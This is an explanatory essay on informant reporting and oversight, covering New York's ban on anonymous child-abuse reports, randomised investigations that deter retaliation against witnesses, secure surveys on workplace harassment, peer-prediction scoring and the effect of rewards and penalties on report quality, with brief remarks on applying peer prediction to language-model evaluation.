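Knowingly making a false report to New York's child-abuse hotline is a crime, but the state rarely punishes it. Gothamist's *Should NY ban anonymous child abuse reports?* found that police arrested only 19 people in a year with false reporting of abuse as the main charge. If callers told even 1,000 deliberate lies that year, each lie had about a 2% chance of leading to arrest. To deter a caller from lying, the punishment would have had to be more than fifty times the caller's gain. Dale Margolin Cecka, a law professor who has studied the problem, told Gothamist that prosecutors struggle to bring such cases partly because the callers are often anonymous.

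The hotline also gave liars an unusually large reward. ProPublica's *New York Bans Anonymous Child Welfare Reports* explains that a call automatically led to a search of the accused person's home, and often a strip search of the children, even if the caller gave no details and investigators had already dismissed the same allegation several times. Officials searched one Brooklyn mother's apartment dozens of times because a former acquaintance kept calling, and never found that she had mistreated her children. When an overseer acts on every report, informants control when it acts. New York could have made false calls less useful by changing how it responded to them, whether or not it knew who was calling.

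On December 19, 2025, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law banning anonymous child abuse reports, which was due to take effect in the summer of 2026. NYU Law's *Family Defense Clinic achieves legislative reform of child abuse reporting* calls New York the second state to ban them, after Texas. Newsday calls it the third, which fits Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a blog post that lists earlier bans in Texas and Arkansas. But the Texas Tribune's *New Texas laws favor parents in child abuse investigations* (2023) counted at least 19 other states that required reporters to give their names before Texas did. The higher count probably includes states whose laws ask for a name but whose hotlines still accept callers who refuse to give one.

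Anonymous reports of child abuse or neglect are less likely than others to be substantiated. ProPublica cites federal statistics in which investigators judged 96% of anonymous calls baseless, compared with 83% of all allegations. In New York City, investigators substantiated 6.7% of anonymous reports in 2023, according to the Legal Aid Society's *Statement on Governor Hochul Signing the Anti-Harassment in Reporting Act Into Law* (2025), which welcomed the Act's ban on anonymous reports.

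Investigators may fail to substantiate an honest report because the caller misunderstood what he saw or because they missed real abuse. Anonymity can itself lower the substantiation rate, because a caseworker can't call back to ask which child the caller meant or when he heard the screams. The gap in substantiation rates between anonymous and named callers therefore exaggerates the difference in their honesty by an unknown amount.

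KETR (2023), a Texas radio station, citing a group of children's charities that opposed the ban on anonymous reports, reported that about 1,000 of the roughly 12,000 made in the state in the previous year were accurate. The effect of a ban depends on who is willing to give a name. If half of the callers with accurate reports were willing, but only a tenth of the others, Texas would receive 500 accurate reports and 1,100 inaccurate ones. The accurate share would rise from 8% to 31%, but the state would miss 500 real cases.

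Nobody appears to have published figures showing what happened to true and false reports after a ban on anonymous reporting. Child Welfare Monitor gives only totals. Between 2023 and 2024, referrals fell from 249,283 to 233,112 in Texas (6%) and from 63,732 to 57,371 in Arkansas (10%). The fall in Texas was larger than the total number of anonymous claims in 2022, so the ban probably doesn't explain all of it. Agencies around the country were also discouraging teachers and other professionals from reporting families whose real problem was poverty. The totals would look much the same whether the missing callers were mostly malicious or mostly frightened.

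The bans end anonymity but keep callers' names confidential. The authorities learn who is calling, so they can ask about motives and punish lies, but they officially don't tell the accused person, which limits the risk of retaliation. According to Reason's *Texas Tries To Rein in False Accusations of Child Abuse*, the Texas bill also required callers to say where their information came from, which helps to separate witnesses from people repeating rumours. Under the bill's text, published by the Texas Legislature, hotline staff must tell callers who refuse to give a name that they can report to the police instead.

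### Acting without a report

Keeping an informant's name secret doesn't help if the overseer's actions give her away. If only one employee could have seen a manager stealing, the manager will know whom to blame when an investigation begins. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, show that an overseer who responds too closely to reports can stop receiving them. They propose weakening the link between reports and action, so that the overseer sometimes acts without a report and sometimes ignores one.

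Suppose a manager who is stealing from his company warns the only witness that he will sack her if anyone investigates him. If the company investigates whenever she reports him and never otherwise, she stays silent, so there is no investigation and he never has to carry out the threat.

Now suppose the company investigates 60% of managers whose employees report them and 40% of the rest. An investigation costs the thief 30, and sacking a good employee costs him 20. If he makes the threat, she stays silent, but he still has a 40% chance of being investigated. If that happens, he has to sack her even though she didn't report him, or people will stop believing his threats. His expected loss is 0.4 × (30 + 20) = 20. If he makes no threat and she reports him, his expected loss is 0.6 × 30 = 18, so he is better off not threatening her.

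More generally, let *h* be the chance of an investigation after a report and *l* the chance without one. If an investigation costs the manager *D* and retaliation costs him *K*, a threat is not worth making when

*l*(*D* + *K*) > *hD*.

This can't hold if *l* is zero, however much a manager would lose by retaliating, because a successful threat never has to be carried out. The formula also shows why it helps to ignore some reports. If the company followed up every report, it would have to investigate more than 60% of the other managers to make the threat unprofitable.

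This protection leads the company to investigate innocent people. If 10 of its 100 managers are thieves and every employee reports honestly, it will investigate 6 thieves and 36 innocent managers. Choosing 42 managers at random would catch about 4 thieves, so the reports help only a little. The company can do better if retaliation costs managers more, for example because sacked employees can sue. If sacking a witness costs the manager 100, the company can investigate 90% of reported managers and 21% of the others. It then catches 9 of the 10 thieves and investigates about 19 innocent managers.

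The method protects an informant by subjecting innocent people to the overseer's response, so it suits overseers whose first response is mild. An innocent manager may be able to tolerate an audit of his accounts, but nobody could justify arresting or shooting innocent people to protect an informant.

Randomly changing some survey answers to protect people who report harassment has had one substantial test in the workplace. In *Secure Survey Design as a Tool for Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, González-Torres and colleagues (2023) conducted a telephone survey of 2,245 workers at two garment factories in Bangladesh. They asked some workers directly whether their supervisors had harassed them. For others, the survey recorded every "yes" as given but randomly changed some "no" answers to "yes", so a worker with a recorded "yes" could plausibly deny having complained.

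| Behaviour by supervisor | Reported when asked directly | Estimated with altered answers |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 8.7% | 13.5% |
| Physical harassment | 1.9% | 5.7% |
| Sexual harassment | 2.8% | 7.7% |

The researchers could remove the invented complaints from the totals because they knew how often the survey added them. If a share *s* of "no" answers becomes "yes" and a share *y* of all the records show a complaint, then

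share of workers who really said yes = (*y* − *s*)/(1 − *s*).

But the company can't tell which individual complaints are real. If 7.7% of workers say yes and the survey changes 20% of the other answers to yes, about 26% of the records will show a complaint, and the survey will have created more than 70% of those complaints. Boudreau and colleagues therefore suggest mild responses, such as sending a supervisor to a training seminar or moving the worker to another team, and say that firing someone would require further investigation. They also found that most teams with physical or sexual harassment had only one worker reporting it, so a rule requiring a second complainant would have missed most of these cases.

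The increase could include some false accusations, because altered answers protect liars as well as victims. *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (Chassang and Zehnder, 2024) tested the method in laboratory experiments. The method produced better information than direct questions, but also some false accusations. The paper compared it with an older technique, randomised response, in which people privately use something like a coin toss to decide whether to answer truthfully or just say "yes". In theory, randomised response should not help frightened people, because it leaves the decision to them and they can ignore the coin and say "no". It worked better than the theory predicted.

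### Paying people to predict each other

An overseer that can't check reports against the facts can compare them with each other. But rewarding people simply for agreeing encourages them to say what they expect others to say. For example, a buyer who has a bad experience with an eBay seller everyone else praises will still expect the next buyer to be happy, so a reward for agreement gives him a reason to hide his complaint.

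Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed a solution called peer prediction, which pays each person according to how well their report predicts someone else's, beyond what everyone already expected. In their main example, half of all products (restaurants, for example) are good, and people have a good experience with 85% of good products and 45% of bad ones.

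A diner who has a bad meal should lower her opinion of the restaurant, but the next diner still has a 54% chance of enjoying his meal. After a good meal, the chance is 71%. The diner only has to report "good" or "bad", and the system turns her report into a forecast of what the next diner will say. Her score is the natural logarithm of the forecast probability of his actual report.

| Her report | Forecast that he says "good" | Her score if he says "good" | Her score if he says "bad" |
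|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 71% | −0.34 | −1.24 |
| Bad | 54% | −0.62 | −0.78 |

If a diner has a bad meal and says so, her expected score is 0.54 × (−0.62) + 0.46 × (−0.78), or about −0.69. If she lies and says it was good, her expected score is about −0.75. She therefore does better by telling the truth, even though the next diner is more likely to disagree with her than to agree. The system can add a fixed amount to every score so that nobody ends up owing money.

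A diner does best by reporting honestly only if she expects the next diner to be honest. If all the diners agree to say "good" however the meal was, each scores −0.34, while honest diners average about −0.63. Miller and colleagues suggest making raters fund each other's payments, so that they can't all gain by colluding. The system could also wait until everyone has reported before randomly choosing whose reports to compare, and ask an outside expert to investigate suspicious patterns. These measures make small conspiracies harder to organise, but using an expert brings back the checking that the method was meant to avoid.

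Outside stakes are a bigger problem for an overseer with interested informants. In the example, lying about a bad meal lowers the expected score by less than 0.07 points. If the owner's cousin stands to gain $50 from a good review, each point would have to be worth more than $700 to keep him honest. One diner's payment could then vary by over $600 depending on what a stranger reported. The restaurant guide doesn't know who the cousin is, so it would have to offer everyone those payments, and he would still lie if he had $1,000 at stake.

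Peer prediction also needs someone else who knows something relevant. If only one villager saw his neighbour carry food to the rebels, another villager's report will be the same whether the story is true or not, so comparing their reports can't reward the truth. The system must also know roughly how reports relate to each other. An informant with private knowledge of what the next person will say may do better by matching that person's report instead of saying what he saw.

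Since 2025, researchers have adapted the idea to evaluating and training language models on questions that have no supplied correct answers. A small model estimates how much one system's answer helps to predict another's, and answers that help score higher. In one set of experiments, which used estimating models of 0.135 billion to 7 billion parameters, these scores predicted honesty better than an AI judge's opinion did when the systems under evaluation were much more capable than the model assessing them. The estimating model only has to estimate whether the answers fit together, so it doesn't need to recognise a clever falsehood as a judge would.

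But language models often make the same mistakes, as the panels of AI judges in *SLMJury* did. If two models learned the same myth from the web, each one's wrong answer will predict the other's very well. To use peer prediction against planted text, a developer would need models that drew on different sources.

### When rewards bring in worse reports

People often keep useful information to themselves because reporting it takes time and mainly benefits others. A reward can persuade them to report it, but it also attracts people who have no useful information. Slashdot, a technology news site, gave users points for rating comments. Miller and colleagues mention that the site's staff noticed some ratings arriving faster than anyone could have read the comments, which they called "vote dumping". Some people report without payment. In a large sample of eBay transactions from 1999, more than half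 received feedback, although the site did not pay for it.

Paying only for reports that turn out to be correct is an improvement, but it can still encourage guessing. Suppose that an informant thinks a suspect has a chance *b* of being guilty, that a report takes effort worth *k*, and that a correct one earns a reward *R*. He will report the suspect when

*b* > *k*/*R*.

If the effort is worth 1 and the reward is 100, he will name anyone with more than a 1% chance of being guilty. In the imaginary village, 2% of people help the rebels, so he would profit from naming somebody at random. If the reward adds 100 randomly chosen people to the army's list of 26, about 2 of them will be helping the rebels and 98 will be innocent. The list will then have 8 guilty names instead of 6, but the guilty share will fall from 23% to about 6%.

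That could be a good trade-off for a tax office that can check 100 names in an afternoon against records the informants can't alter, but it would be a terrible one for an army that shoots people without checking. A reward also gives people a reason to fabricate evidence to confirm their story and, as in Bergemann's coercion model, to name strangers as well as enemies.

The overseer can discourage guessing by making people pay *F* for reports that turn out to be wrong. They will then report someone only when

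*b* > (*k* + *F*)/(*R* + *F*).

If an informant gains 100 for a correct report and loses 100 for a false one, reporting is worthwhile only if he is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of 900, he must be more than 90% sure. The right penalty depends on what the overseer does with the report. Police who follow up every tip discreetly may want to hear from someone who is only 10% sure that a neighbour is planning a bombing, and even a penalty of 100 would deter him from reporting.

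Language models reduce *k*, because one person can use them to write hundreds of plausible reports in an hour. If the effort falls from 1 to 0.01, a reward of 100 makes it worth reporting anyone with more than a 0.01% chance of being guilty. A penalty of 10 would raise that threshold to about 9%, if the overseer can collect it.
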